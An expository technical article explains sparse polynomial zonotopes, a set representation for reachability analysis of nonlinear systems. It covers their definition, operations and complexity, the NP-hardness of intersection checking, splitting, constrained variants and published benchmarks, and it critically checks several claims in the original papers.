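# Sparse polynomial zonotopes in reachability analysis

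## What a sparse polynomial zonotope is

A sparse polynomial zonotope (SPZ) is a format for storing sets of points on a computer. It describes a region of n-dimensional space, which can be curved and non-convex, as the image of a box under a polynomial map, and it stores only the polynomial's nonzero terms. Its main use is reachability analysis, the computation of all states that a system such as a vehicle, a robot or a chemical reactor can reach. Kochdumper and Althoff introduced the format in a January 2019 preprint, *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes*, when Kochdumper was a doctoral student in Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich. The article appeared online in *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control* in September 2020 and in print in September 2021.

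### Reachable sets and enclosures

Industry mostly checks control systems by simulation and testing. A simulation follows one trajectory from one initial state under one sequence of disturbances. As Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021) point out in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, nobody can run all the scenarios, so simulation can expose a fault but cannot prove that there is none. Reachability analysis instead works with the reachable set, which contains all states that the system can be in at a given time, or during a given interval, over all allowed initial states and inputs. If that set contains no unsafe state, no trajectory leads to one.

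No one can compute the exact reachable set of a general nonlinear system, and for many types of system no algorithm can decide in finitely many steps whether the system can reach a given state. Reachability analysis therefore usually computes an enclosure (or over-approximation), a set that is certain to contain the reachable set. If the enclosure contains no unsafe states, the system is safe. If it contains some, the system may still be safe, because those states may not be reachable. A loose enclosure can therefore make a safe system impossible to verify, though it never gives a false proof of safety. Kochdumper (2022) explains in *Extensions of Polynomial Zonotopes and their Application to Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* that proving a system unsafe requires a set that is certain to lie inside the reachable set.

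Looseness also accumulates. The methods relevant here advance in short time steps, each starting from the enclosure that the previous step produced, so any looseness added in one step carries into the next and may grow. This is called the wrapping effect.

The shape of the stored sets matters for the same reason. A set is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. Under linear dynamics, a convex set of states stays convex at every later moment, but under nonlinear dynamics it generally does not. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²) bends the flat segment from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) into an arc of a parabola. Any convex set that contains the arc must also cover the area between the arc and the straight line joining its ends. One can cut the set into small, nearly flat pieces and follow each separately, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially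 with the number of variables that cause the error. Althoff (2013) argues in *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems using Conservative Polynomialization and Non-Convex Sets* that approximating the dynamics by a polynomial is wasted effort if the result is then stored in a convex set, since convex sets "only work well for linear maps".

### Zonotopes, Taylor models and the dependency problem

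A zonotope is the set of all points given by a centre plus a sum of vectors, called generators, each multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1. For example, the centre (0, 0) and generators (1, 0) and (1, 1) give the points (1, 0)α1 + (1, 1)α2, which form a parallelogram with corners (2, 1), (0, 1), (−2, −1) and (0, −1). Every zonotope is convex and symmetric about its centre.

Zonotopes are popular because they are compact and linear operations on them are easy. To apply a matrix to a zonotope, one multiplies the centre and each generator by the matrix. To add two zonotopes, one adds the centres and combines the two lists of generators. Describing the same shape by its flat faces can take far more storage. Kochdumper gives the maximum number of faces for l generators in n dimensions as twice the binomial coefficient "l choose n − 1". A zonotope with 20 generators in five dimensions can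 therefore have up to 9,690 faces, while its centre and generators are only 21 vectors.

A Taylor model can represent curved sets. It consists of a polynomial over a box plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. For example, 1 + x + x²/2 + [−0.03, 0.03] is a Taylor model of eˣ for x between −0.5 and 0.5, because it contains eˣ for every x in that range. In reachability analysis, the polynomial approximates the solution of the differential equation as a function of time and initial state.

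The polynomial also records which quantities depend on the same variable. The dependency problem is the error that arises when a computation drops that link. For example, if x ranges over [−1, 1], then x + x² takes values from −0.25 to 2. Bounding x by [−1, 1] and x² by [0, 1] and adding the two intervals gives [−1, 2], which is a valid enclosure but a loose one, because the sum now allows x = −1 together with x² = 0. Ordinary zonotopes have this problem as soon as a nonlinear term appears, since they cannot record that one factor is the square of another.

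### The 2013 polynomial zonotopes

Althoff introduced polynomial zonotopes in 2013 to represent curved sets that can still be handled like zonotopes. A polynomial zonotope has a starting point and two kinds of generator. Some generators are multiplied by products of shared factors, such as α1, α1α2 or α2². The others are each multiplied by a factor of their own, as in an ordinary zonotope. Althoff also noted that polynomial zonotopes and Taylor models over a box can represent the same sets. But polynomial zonotopes separate shared from unshared factors, which makes it easier to enclose the set in a zonotope or reduce the number of generators.

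The weakness of this version is its storage. It fixes a maximum degree in advance and reserves a generator for every combination of shared factors up to that degree, even those the set does not use. With p factors and degree μ, the number of slots, including the constant term, is the binomial coefficient C(μ + p, p). For 20 factors, this gives a manageable 231 slots at degree 2 but 30,045,015 at degree 10.

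Kochdumper and Althoff compare that number with the one-dimensional set of all values of α1 · α2 · … · α19 · α20¹⁰, which the sparse form stores with a single generator. The comparison contains a slip, because the term has total degree 29. A format limited to degree 10 could not hold it, and one limited to degree 29 would need about 28 trillion slots. Kochdumper's thesis instead uses the sum α1 + … + α19 + α20¹⁰, which fits within degree 10 and takes 20 generators in sparse form. That is still far fewer than thirty million, but the example was chosen for effect. The saving depends on how many of the possible terms are absent, and a polynomial that contains all of them gains nothing from sparse storage.

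Fixing the maximum degree also loses precision, because multiplying polynomials raises their degree and any terms above the limit have to be replaced with a cruder approximation. The sparse form avoids this because it doesn't limit the degree.

### The definition, with an example

An SPZ in n dimensions consists of a centre c and four further pieces of data:

- the dependent generators, h vectors that form the columns of a matrix G;
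- the independent generators, q vectors that form the columns of a matrix G_I;
- the exponent matrix E, a table of whole numbers with one row for each of the p dependent factors and one column for each dependent generator;
- a list of identifiers, one whole number per dependent factor.

The set consists of all points

c + Σᵢ (α1^E(1,i) · α2^E(2,i) · … · αp^E(p,i)) Gᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼ G_I,ⱼ

where every αk and every βj ranges over [−1, 1]. Here Gᵢ is the i-th dependent generator, and the i-th column of E says which power of each α multiplies it. The α's are the dependent factors, since one of them may appear in several terms. Each β is an independent factor and multiplies exactly one generator. The 2019 paper treats the centre as one more dependent generator, with a column of zeros in the exponent matrix. The thesis writes it separately, and the sets are the same.

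Kochdumper and Althoff illustrate the definition with a set in the plane that has two dependent factors and one independent factor:

(4, 4) + (2, 0)α1 + (1, 2)α2 + (2, 2)α1³α2 + (1, 0)β1

Its exponent matrix has three columns, one for each dependent generator:

| | (2, 0) | (1, 2) | (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| power of α1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| power of α2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

We can build the set one term at a time, starting from the centre (4, 4). Adding (2, 0)α1 stretches this point into a horizontal segment from (2, 4) to (6, 4). Adding (1, 2)α2 sweeps the segment diagonally into a parallelogram with corners (1, 2), (5, 2), (7, 6) and (3, 6). So far this is an ordinary zonotope.

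The term (2, 2)α1³α2 uses only the existing factors, so each point of the parallelogram moves by an amount that depends on its values of α1 and α2. The corner (7, 6), where both factors are 1, moves to (9, 8). The corner (3, 6), where α1 is −1 and α2 is 1, moves to (1, 4). Points with α1 = 0 stay where they are. The straight edge between the two corners becomes a curve.

Finally, (1, 0)β1 shifts each point horizontally by up to 1 in either direction. The resulting set is not convex. It contains (4, 6), from α1 = 0, α2 = 1 and β1 = −1, and (8, 8), from α1 = α2 = 1 and β1 = −1, but not their midpoint (6, 7), because the smallest first coordinate at height 7 is about 6.59.

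The exponent matrix records how the product α1³α2 in the same example depends on α1 and α2. If a computation replaced this product with a new, independent factor, the set would become a zonotope that extends to (−2, 0), although no point of the true set has a first coordinate below 0.

### Why independent factors stay

The β's are not strictly necessary, because renaming each one as a new α with exponent 1 leaves the set unchanged. Kochdumper and Althoff keep them for speed. Computations on the dependent part are exact but slow, because multiplying polynomials produces a new term for every pair of old ones. For the independent part, the algorithms usually compute a zonotope that encloses the result. This is fast but often loses precision, because the enclosure drops the links between terms. Kochdumper writes that in practice one usually makes the large generators dependent and the small ones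 independent, to limit this loss.

### Identifiers and two kinds of addition

The identifiers show whether two SPZs that both contain a factor α1 share the same α1, which the formula alone does not specify. If the identifiers match, the factor is the same. This matters most when adding two sets.

The Minkowski sum contains all sums of a point from one set and a point from the other, chosen independently. It is appropriate when the two quantities are unrelated, such as a state and an unknown disturbance. To compute it, one adds the centres, places the generators side by side, and gives every dependent factor a new identifier, which removes any link between the two sets.

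Exact addition keeps the factors that two sets share, so it only adds points that have the same values of those factors. It first rewrites both exponent matrices to use a common list of identifiers, adding a row of zeros for each factor a set lacks. It then joins the two generator matrices side by side, does the same with the exponent matrices, and merges columns with equal exponents by adding their generators.

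The smallest example is X = {α}, with α in [−1, 1], and its mirror image −X = {−α}. As sets, both are the interval [−1, 1]. Their Minkowski sum is [−2, 2], because it lets the values from X and −X vary independently. Exact addition uses the same α in both terms, so the generators 1 and −1 add to 0 and the result is {0}, which is correct when a quantity is subtracted from itself.

Exact addition is exact only for the dependent part. Independent factors have no identifiers, so exact addition treats them as unrelated even when they come from the same source. Subtracting the two-dimensional example from itself in this way cancels all the α terms, but (1, 0)β1 leaves a horizontal segment from (−2, 0) to (2, 0) instead of a single point. This result is still much tighter than the Minkowski sum of the set and its mirror image, which extends from −10 to 10 in the first coordinate and from −8 to 8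 in the second.

Reachability algorithms need such sums constantly, because the next state is roughly a linear function of the current state plus a nonlinear correction that depends on the same state. Kochdumper gives the simplified case of the set of all s + Ms, where s ranges over an SPZ without independent generators and M is a fixed matrix. Exact addition of the SPZ and its image under M gives precisely this set, while the Minkowski sum gives a visibly larger region. In this case one could instead apply the single matrix I + M, where I is the identity matrix, but more complicated formulas generally have no such shortcut.

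The opposite mistake, giving two unrelated quantities the same identifier, is more serious. Exact addition would then cancel differences that can actually occur, and the result could be too small to be an enclosure. Each new factor must therefore have a unique identifier.

Althoff already used an exact addition in 2013, for one step of the algorithm in which both sets have the same dependent factors, so generators in matching positions can be summed. Identifiers extend this to sets that share only some of their factors. Kochdumper and Althoff note that Christophe Combastel and Ali Zolghadri also use unique identifiers to track dependencies in a 2019 article on state estimation with "symbolic zonotopes", and refer to it for a way to generate the identifiers.

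Combastel (2020), in *Functional sets with typed symbols*, proposed "polynotopes", which extend SPZs by giving each symbol a type. A symbol may range over an interval, as in an SPZ, or be discrete, either signed (−1 or 1) or boolean (0 or 1), so one polynomial expression can describe a system that mixes continuous motion with switching.

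## Which operations are exact, approximate or hard

Verification algorithms repeatedly apply the same few operations to sets, so a set format is useful only if those operations require little computation and enlarge the set only slightly. A format is closed under an operation if it can always represent the result exactly. SPZs are closed under most of the operations below, but not all of them, although Kochdumper and Althoff describe SPZs as "closed under all relevant operations".

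| Operation | Result | Cost in the dimension n |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication by an m × n matrix | Exact | O(mn²) |
| Minkowski sum of two SPZs | Exact | O(n) |
| Cartesian product of two SPZs | Exact | O(n) |
| Quadratic map with m outputs | Exact without independent generators, otherwise an enclosure | O(n³ log n + n³m) |
| "Convex hull" as the 2019 paper defines it | Exact without independent generators, otherwise an enclosure | O(n²) |
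| Intersection | In general not an SPZ | NP-hard even to decide whether it is empty |

The notation O(n²) means that the number of arithmetic steps grows at most in proportion to n². The bounds come from Kochdumper and Althoff, who derive one for each operation. They assume that the numbers of factors and generators stay proportional to n, which is true only if the algorithm regularly cuts them back by order reduction. They also don't count the work of placing matrices side by side, so the Minkowski sum and the Cartesian product, which stacks the coordinates of a point from each set, take few steps, almost all of them to issue new identifiers.

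### The quadratic map

A quadratic map takes a point s to a new point whose i-th coordinate is sᵀQᵢs, where Q₁ to Qₘ are fixed matrices. Reachability algorithms need it for the second-order terms of a Taylor expansion. To see what it does to an SPZ without independent generators, write each point as s = Σⱼ α^eⱼ gⱼ. Here gⱼ is a generator (counting the centre as one), eⱼ is its column of the exponent matrix, and α^eⱼ is the corresponding product of factors. Substituting this into the map gives

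sᵀQᵢs = Σⱼ Σₗ α^(eⱼ + eₗ) · gⱼᵀQᵢgₗ

So exponents add and generators multiply. The result is again a polynomial in the same factors, with nothing lost.

Take the product x₁x₂ of the two coordinates in the running example, leaving out β1 for the moment. The coordinates are x₁ = 4 + 2α1 + α2 + 2α1³α2 and x₂ = 4 + 2α2 + 2α1³α2. Multiplying them out gives twelve terms, which merge into nine:

16 + 8α1 + 12α2 + 4α1α2 + 16α1³α2 + 4α1⁴α2 + 2α2² + 6α1³α2² + 4α1⁶α2²

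The independent factor adds β1 to x₁, and so adds β1x₂ = 4β1 + 2α2β1 + 2α1³α2β1 to the product. An exact result would keep these three terms. Kochdumper and Althoff instead enclose all terms that contain an independent factor in a zonotope, which here gives each of the three terms its own new factor. Together they can then contribute anything from −8 to 8, even at α1 = 1 and α2 = −1, where x₂ is 0 and the true contribution is therefore 0 for every β1.

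Treating the β's as additional α's would make the quadratic map exact for any SPZ, but it would add to the dependent generators, whose number already grows fast. According to Kochdumper, a single map can turn h dependent generators into h² + 2h, so 50 can become 2,600. Kochdumper also shows that a sequence of quadratic maps can produce any polynomial map of higher degree, so SPZs are closed under all polynomial maps.

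### Where closure fails

The convex hull of two sets is the smallest convex set that contains both. Kochdumper and Althoff instead define it as all points on segments that join a point of the first set to a point of the second. The two definitions agree for convex sets, so their proof that an SPZ can represent any bounded polytope still works, because it can add the corners one at a time. The definitions can differ for nonconvex sets. Let the first set be the parabola arc of all points (α, α²) and the second the single point (0, −5). The true convex hull contains (0, 1), the midpoint of (−1, 1) and (1, 1), but their definition doesn't join these two points because both lie on the arc. The only segment points with first coordinate 0 have a second coordinate between −5 and 0, so the result omits (0, 1) and is not convex.

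Kochdumper's thesis corrects the operation's name to "linear combination", notes that this operation is enough for many reachability algorithms, and gives a separate formula for the convex hull. That formula first joins the points within each set and then joins the two results. It assumes that every point in the convex hull of a connected set lies on a segment between two of the set's points, which is true in the plane but not in general. In four dimensions, the segments between points of the curve (α, α², α³, α⁴) have only three free parameters (two endpoints and a position between them), so they cannot fill the curve's four-dimensional hull. The formula can therefore miss points in higher dimensions. Repeating the joining step fixes this, because each round doubles the number of points that can be combined, and n + 1 points always suffice in n dimensions. SPZs are thus closed under the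 true convex hull, but computing it has a higher complexity than the table gives for the linear combination.

Intersection and union cannot always be exact, because the result may not be an SPZ. An SPZ is the continuous image of a box, so it is connected, but the union of two disjoint SPZs has two pieces. An intersection can also be disconnected. For example, the parabola arc meets the horizontal segment of all points (α, 0.25) only at (−0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.25). This is a problem for hybrid systems, which switch from one differential equation to another when the state enters a certain region, because the algorithm has to intersect the reachable set with that region. Kochdumper and Althoff list three workarounds: intersecting a zonotope enclosure instead, using a method that avoids the intersection, or enclosing the intersection in a new SPZ.

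SPZs are also not closed under common non-polynomial functions such as the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which many neural networks apply to their intermediate values. Applying the sigmoid to only the second coordinate of the segment of all points (α, α) gives a piece of the sigmoid's graph. This piece is not an SPZ, because every SPZ is semialgebraic, meaning that finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities describe it. If the piece were semialgebraic, some nonzero polynomial in x and eˣ would be zero over a whole interval, and no such polynomial exists.

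The simpler function max(0, x), also common in neural networks, causes the same problem for a different reason. It turns the segment into a line with a bend at the origin. If polynomials p and q gave the two coordinates of that bent line, q(q − p) would be zero for all factor values. A product of polynomials is zero everywhere only if one of them is, so either q = 0 or q = p everywhere, and each covers only one side of the bend.

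A verification tool has to approximate such functions with polynomials and add a bound on the error. "Closed under all relevant operations" is therefore fair for the polynomial steps of a reachability algorithm, but too strong in general.

### Enclosing an SPZ in a zonotope

The simplest way to answer a question about an SPZ is to enclose the SPZ in a zonotope and answer the question for the zonotope. The enclosure replaces each product of factors with a new factor that appears nowhere else. A product in which all exponents are even, such as α1²α2⁴, cannot be negative, so the method gives it the range [0, 1] instead of [−1, 1]. It does this by adding half of the product's generator to the centre and keeping the other half as a generator. Computing the enclosure has complexity O(n²).

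Suppose that the states with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 are unsafe and that the running example is the reachable set. Adding its two coordinates gives

x₁ + x₂ = 8 + 2α1 + 3α2 + 4α1³α2 + β1

Huang, Luo and colleagues (2023) use this case as an example in *On the Difficulty of Intersection Checking with Polynomial Zonotopes* and find an exact minimum of 2, which the set reaches at the point (2, 0), where α1 = 1 and α2 = β1 = −1. The system is therefore safe. In the zonotope enclosure, however, all four terms can take their lowest values at once, so the minimum is 8 − 2 − 3 − 4 − 1 = −2. The enclosure overlaps the unsafe region, so the test is inconclusive.

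One can also bound the polynomial 2α1 + 3α2 + 4α1³α2 directly, without using a zonotope. Kochdumper and Althoff suggest several methods for this, including Bernstein polynomials and verified global optimisation. Only the polynomial is difficult to bound, since the exact contribution of the independent factors is a sum of absolute values.

### Why intersection checking is hard

Huang and colleagues proved that deciding whether an SPZ meets a half-space is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would give one for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. The problem remains NP-hard even if every term is a product of two different factors, each with exponent 1.

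The proof starts from a known hard problem about graphs. A graph is bipartite if one can sort its vertices into two groups so that every edge runs between the groups. The problem is to find the smallest number of edges whose removal makes a given graph bipartite. Huang and colleagues translate it as follows:

1. Give each vertex i a factor αᵢ, and add the term ½αᵢαⱼ for each edge between vertices i and j. The sum is a one-dimensional SPZ.
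2. Since the sum is linear in each factor separately, it has a minimum at which every factor is −1 or 1. These values sort the vertices into two groups.
3. An edge inside a group contributes ½ and an edge between the groups contributes −½. Adding half the number of edges to the sum therefore gives the number of edges inside the groups, which are the ones to remove.

For a triangle, the best way to sort the vertices into two groups leaves one edge inside a group. The minimum of the sum is ½ − ½ − ½ = −½, and adding 3/2 gives the correct count of 1. The zonotope enclosure gives a minimum of −3/2, and so an incorrect count of 0.

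The SPZ in this proof has only one dimension, so the hardness comes from the number of factors. The operations in the table have low complexity because each only rewrites a formula, but the algorithm may need much more computation at the end, when it has to determine what the formula implies. Huang and colleagues write that SPZs "are not a panacea". In their 2019 paper, Kochdumper and Althoff give a complexity of O(2^(n²)) for enclosing an SPZ in a polytope, so the paper's claim that all operations have polynomial complexity does not cover every conversion in it.

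### Splitting

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many intersection checks are easy. The usual algorithm begins with the zonotope enclosure. If the enclosure does not intersect the unsafe region, neither does the SPZ. Otherwise the algorithm tests a sample point of the SPZ, and if that point is unsafe, the two sets intersect. If neither test settles the question, the algorithm splits the range of one factor at 0 and repeats the procedure for both halves. It replaces the factor α by (1 + α)/2 in one half and by −(1 + α)/2 in the other, so that α has the standard range again.

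In the running example, splitting along α2 gives a minimum of 1 for the half with positive α2, which is therefore safe. The other half still has a minimum of −2, but splitting it along α1 gives minima of 1.5 and 1.25, so three pieces are enough to prove the whole set safe. Splitting along α1 first instead gives minima of 0 and −1, which leaves both halves undecided.

Huang and colleagues found two reasons to doubt that this always works. The first is that the error of a zonotope enclosure can be arbitrarily large. For example, the polynomial 4α³ − 3α stays within [−1, 1], but its enclosure is [−7, 7]. It is a Chebyshev polynomial, and these all stay within [−1, 1] while their coefficients grow with degree. The next odd one, 16α⁵ − 20α³ + 5α, has the enclosure [−41, 41].

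Splitting can also make the enclosure worse. The enclosure of {α²} is [0, 1], which is exact. After a split, both halves become {(1 + 2α + α²)/4}. The enclosure of each half treats α and α² as unrelated, so it is [−1/4, 1].

Even so, they proved that the enclosures converge to the true set if the algorithm splits the factors in turn, or at least keeps returning to each one. After each full round of splits, the total size of the dependent generators in every piece is at most 1 − (½)^d times what it was before, where d is the largest sum of exponents in any term. The algorithm will therefore eventually prove any safe set safe when the unsafe region is a closed half-space. If the set only touches the region, the algorithm may run forever, because every enclosure intersects the region and the samples may all miss the point of contact.

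The guarantee is a weak guide to running time. In the running example, the term α1³α2 makes d equal to 4, so the ratio is 15/16. Halving the error bound takes 11 rounds of two splits each, or about four million pieces if the algorithm splits all of them, although three pieces were enough to settle the question above. With many factors, convergence is slow in practice too. Huang and colleagues tried to plot a reachable set with about 50 dependent factors, and after more than an hour of splitting the plot was still far from the true boundary. With that many factors, 40 successive splits would not complete the first round.

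Splitting also destroys sparsity. Substituting (1 + α1)/2 into α1³α2 turns one term into four, and splitting α2 as well turns it into eight. *Sparse Intersection Checking for Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with "denormalized" polynomial zonotopes, whose factors need not range over [−1, 1]. A split can then shorten a factor's range and leave the generators and exponents unchanged. The enclosure no longer grows after a split, because a product of factors cannot take more values over a smaller range, and the paper proves that it still converges. In the best cases, the new check was over 400 times faster and used 550 times less memory. The problem remains NP-hard, since ordinary SPZs are a special case of the new format.

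### Adding equations on the factors

*Constrained Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper and Althoff, 2020) extends sparse polynomial zonotopes to a representation that is closed under intersection and union. A constrained polynomial zonotope is a polynomial zonotope with polynomial equations on its factors, and only factor values that satisfy these equations produce points of the set.

Intersection then only requires keeping the formula of the first set and adding equations that make its point equal some point of the second set. For the parabola arc and the horizontal segment, the points are (α1, α1²) and (α2, 0.25), so the equations are α1 = α2 and α1² = 0.25. They leave only α1 = −0.5 and α1 = 0.5, which give the two correct points. The complexity is O(n² log n).

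To represent the union, Kochdumper and Althoff add two factors whose product must be 1, so that both are 1 or both are −1. A further equation sets all factors of the second set to 0 in the first case and all factors of the first set to 0 in the second case. The new factors also select the matching centre, so each case produces exactly one of the two sets. The operation has complexity O(n³ log n).

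A demonstration encloses the image of a triangle under a function that follows one formula above a parabola and another below it. It cuts the triangle along the parabola, encloses the image of each part and takes the union of the enclosures. The whole computation took 0.63 seconds.

Deciding whether such a set is empty remains hard. The intersection formula gives equations but not their solutions, and the set is empty exactly when the equations have no solution. A fast test for emptiness would therefore quickly decide whether two SPZs intersect, including the SPZs built from graphs, and so would also solve the graph problem quickly.

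Hybrid polynomial zonotopes, a variant from 2025, also allow factors that take only the values −1 and 1, so one formula can describe several separate pieces.

### Testing inclusion

Some applications require checking whether one set lies inside another. When the inner set is an SPZ and the outer set is a polytope, Kochdumper bounds the SPZ in the direction perpendicular to each face and compares the bound with the face's position. A positive result is reliable, but loose bounds can make the test inconclusive.

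The reverse question, whether a set lies inside an SPZ, is much harder. Checking even a single point requires proving that a system of polynomial equations has a solution within the box of factors, and ordinary numerical solvers find solutions only up to rounding error. Kochdumper's method instead uses interval arithmetic to prove that every point of a small box lies in the SPZ. For larger sets, it splits the inner set until each piece fits into a box that passes this test. The computation time for splitting grows exponentially with the dimension.

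## How it tightens reachable sets, and at what cost

Kochdumper and Althoff adapted their reachability algorithm from Althoff's 2013 method and built it mostly from operations that take little computation, namely matrix multiplication, addition, the quadratic map and zonotope enclosure. The algorithm applies to systems of the form x′ = f(x, u), where x is the state, x′ its rate of change and u an uncertain input. It advances in steps of length Δt. Each step produces an enclosure of the states reachable at the end of the step and a looser one for the times in between.

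### One time step

The algorithm first replaces f with its Taylor expansion at a chosen point. The second-order version has a constant, a linear part with matrix A, a quadratic part, and a remainder covering all terms of third order and above.

The linear part is easy. A state x that follows x′ = Ax moves to e^(AΔt)x, so the algorithm multiplies the whole set by the matrix e^(AΔt). It treats the rest of f as an error, which it has to bound over the whole step. But the error depends on which states the system reaches during the step, and those states depend on the error. The algorithm breaks this circle by guessing:

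1. Take the error set from the previous step and enlarge it slightly.
2. Compute the states that the system can reach during the step if the error stays within this guess.
3. Compute the errors that can occur at those states.
4. If they all lie within the guess, accept it. Otherwise, use them as the next guess and repeat.

An accepted guess is safe because a trajectory could leave the computed states only after producing an error outside the guess. In the paper's benchmarks, finding one took one to three rounds.

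A simpler method would now add the whole error to the linear part as if the two were unrelated. The SPZ algorithm first separates out the part of the error that it knows precisely, namely the quadratic part at the start of the step. The quadratic map gives this as an SPZ, V, with the same dependent factors as the current set R. The set at the end of the step is then

e^(AΔt)R ⊞ ΓV ⊕ (error term)

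The matrix Γ gives the effect of a constant input over the step, and V also includes the constant part of f. The sign ⊞ stands for exact addition and ⊕ for the Minkowski sum. The error term covers the uncertain inputs, the remainder, and the change in the quadratic part during the step.

### Order reduction and "restructure"

The quadratic map and the sums all add generators, so each step ends with order reduction. The order of an SPZ is its number of generators divided by its dimension n, and the user sets a maximum, for example 50. The algorithm picks the shortest generators, dependent or independent, encloses them in a zonotope and replaces that with a larger zonotope that has only n generators, all independent. It sets no limit on the exponents, but terms with high powers usually have short generators and so tend to be removed.

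The running example shows what this can cost. Its two shortest generators are (1, 0)β1 and (2, 0)α1. Both are horizontal, so merging them gives (3, 0)β1, and the set becomes

(4, 4) + (1, 2)α2 + (2, 2)α1³α2 + (3, 0)β1

The horizontal shift no longer depends on α₁, so the minimum of x₁ + x₂ falls from 2 to −2. Even an exact check then cannot prove that the set avoids the unsafe states with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.

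Over many steps, order reduction and the error terms make the independent part grow relative to the dependent part. The quadratic map handles independent generators loosely, so the enclosures get worse. The "restructure" operation counters this by turning independent generators into dependent ones. In the reduced example, (3, 0)β1 becomes (3, 0)α3. This does not restore the link to α1, and the minimum stays at −2, but the next quadratic map will track every product that contains α3.

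If an SPZ has more than n independent generators, the restructure operation first replaces them with n, which usually enlarges the set. The algorithm therefore restructures only when the independent part has become too large relative to the dependent part. It encloses each part in a box and checks whether the ratio of the boxes' volumes exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold can make the result tighter, but a very low one enlarges the set too often. The step length matters most, since shorter steps give tighter sets but take longer to compute.

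### A one-dimensional example

Kochdumper and Althoff illustrate the gain with the system x′ = −x + x², the initial set [−1, 1] and a time step of length 1. They write the initial set as {α1} and expand the dynamics around 0, so A is −1 and the quadratic part at the start is α1². The two multipliers are e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368 and Γ = 1 − e⁻¹ ≈ 0.632.

With SPZs, the sum of the two main parts is 0.368α1 + 0.632α1², which ranges over [−0.054, 1]. The zonotope version has to replace α1² with 0.5 + 0.5α2, where α2 is a new factor, so the sum ranges over [−0.368, 1].

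The paper calls [−0.054, 1] "the exact set", but it is the exact sum, not the reachable set. This equation has a closed-form solution, 1/x(1) = 1 + (1/x(0) − 1)e, which takes −1 to about −0.225 and leaves 0 and 1 where they are. The true set is therefore about [−0.225, 1], and the SPZ sum misses part of it because it keeps x² at its starting value for the whole step. For the trajectory from −1, x² falls from 1 to about 0.05, so the sum puts the end point at 0.264 instead of −0.225. The result is guaranteed to enclose the reachable set only once the error term is added.

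With a step this long, the algorithm would never get an error term. If the guessed upper bound on x² is M, the state can rise by up to 0.632(1 + M) during the step. The algorithm adds this rise to the whole initial set, so it has to allow for states up to 1.632 + 0.632M. The square of this bound exceeds M for every M ≥ 0, so the check always fails. The check can succeed only for steps shorter than about 0.23.

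A step of 0.1 gives a fairer picture:

| | Range after a step of 0.1 |
|---|---|
| True reachable set | [−0.826, 1] |
| SPZ, two main parts | [−0.810, 1] |
| SPZ with the error term, at best | [−0.85, 1.05] |
| Zonotope, two main parts | [−0.905, 1] |
| Zonotope with the error term, at best | [−0.95, 1.05] |

SPZs are still clearly tighter on the lower side but no tighter on the upper side, where the error term causes all of the looseness.

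### The four benchmarks of 2019

Kochdumper and Althoff tested the algorithm in MATLAB on a 2.9 GHz quad-core processor. Their first benchmark was the Van der Pol oscillator, x₁′ = x₂ and x₂′ = (1 − x₁²)x₂ − x₁, whose trajectories approach a closed orbit called a limit cycle. Under the same settings, the algorithm took 9.33 seconds using zonotopes, 13.38 using quadratic zonotopes (the 2013 format limited to degree 2) and 16.52 using SPZs. SPZs were the slowest, but they were the only format tight enough to verify the stability of the limit cycle without splitting. With much shorter time steps of 0.0001 seconds, the SPZ after 3.15 seconds closely followed the curved shape of the exact reachable set.

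The second benchmark shows how a slower format can still save time by avoiding splitting. It models a car's drivetrain in 11 dimensions during a hard acceleration, and the task is to prove that the engine torque stays at or above 59 Nm after 1.5 seconds. The dynamics are linear, but the method used to handle switching makes them strongly nonlinear. All three formats succeeded, but zonotopes and quadratic zonotopes needed splitting and took 221 and 93 seconds, while SPZs took 15 seconds. The initial set was half as wide as in the original benchmark, and the paper does not compare the formats at full size.

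The third benchmark is a spacecraft docking manoeuvre with four state variables and three control modes. The spacecraft must approach within a cone, stay below 3.3 metres per minute in the final phase and avoid the station if it aborts. The analysis took 10.1 seconds with SPZs. *ARCH COMP19 Category Report* (Immler and colleagues, 2019) describes the results from ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition between verification tools, where the times were 11.8 seconds for CORA with zonotopes, 18.7 for Flow\*, 172 for Ariadne, 294 for DynIbex and 295 for Isabelle/HOL.

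That comparison is weak evidence about set formats, and the SPZ run's lead of 1.7 seconds over CORA is too small to credit to SPZs. Each team measured on its own computer, and the tools differ in programming language and algorithm. The SPZ run also used a new method by the same authors for intersecting the reachable set with the regions where the controller switches.

The fourth benchmark tests scale with a model of a gene network that has two variables per gene. The computation took 6 seconds for 12 dimensions, 20 seconds for 24, 54 seconds for 36 and 122 seconds for 48. Doubling the dimension from 24 to 48 multiplied the time by about six, while cubic growth would have multiplied it by eight. No other format or tool was run on this problem, so the results show that SPZs can handle 48 dimensions but not whether they do so better than the alternatives.

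The abstract's claim that SPZs "significantly reduce the computation time compared to zonotopes" therefore depends on the drivetrain results. It holds when zonotopes would need splitting, but SPZs are likely to be slower when zonotopes are already tight enough.

### SPZs and Taylor models

Any set described by a Taylor model converts exactly to an SPZ. The conversion rescales each variable to [−1, 1], multiplies out the polynomial and turns the error interval into independent generators. For example, the Taylor model 1 + x + x²/2 + [−0.03, 0.03] for x between −0.5 and 0.5 becomes 1 + 0.5α1 + 0.125α1² + 0.03β1.

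Kochdumper and Althoff give the conversion a worst-case complexity of O(n^(4+n) log n). Because n appears in the exponent, this is another exception to their statement that all operations have polynomial complexity. The high complexity comes from rescaling boxes that are not centred at 0. If x ranges over [0, 2], then x = 1 + α1 and x⁵ expands into six terms. When such powers in many variables are multiplied together, the numbers of terms multiply too. The bound also depends on the assumption that the exponents grow with the dimension. A term of total degree d produces at most 2^d terms, so the conversion stays manageable when the degree is low.

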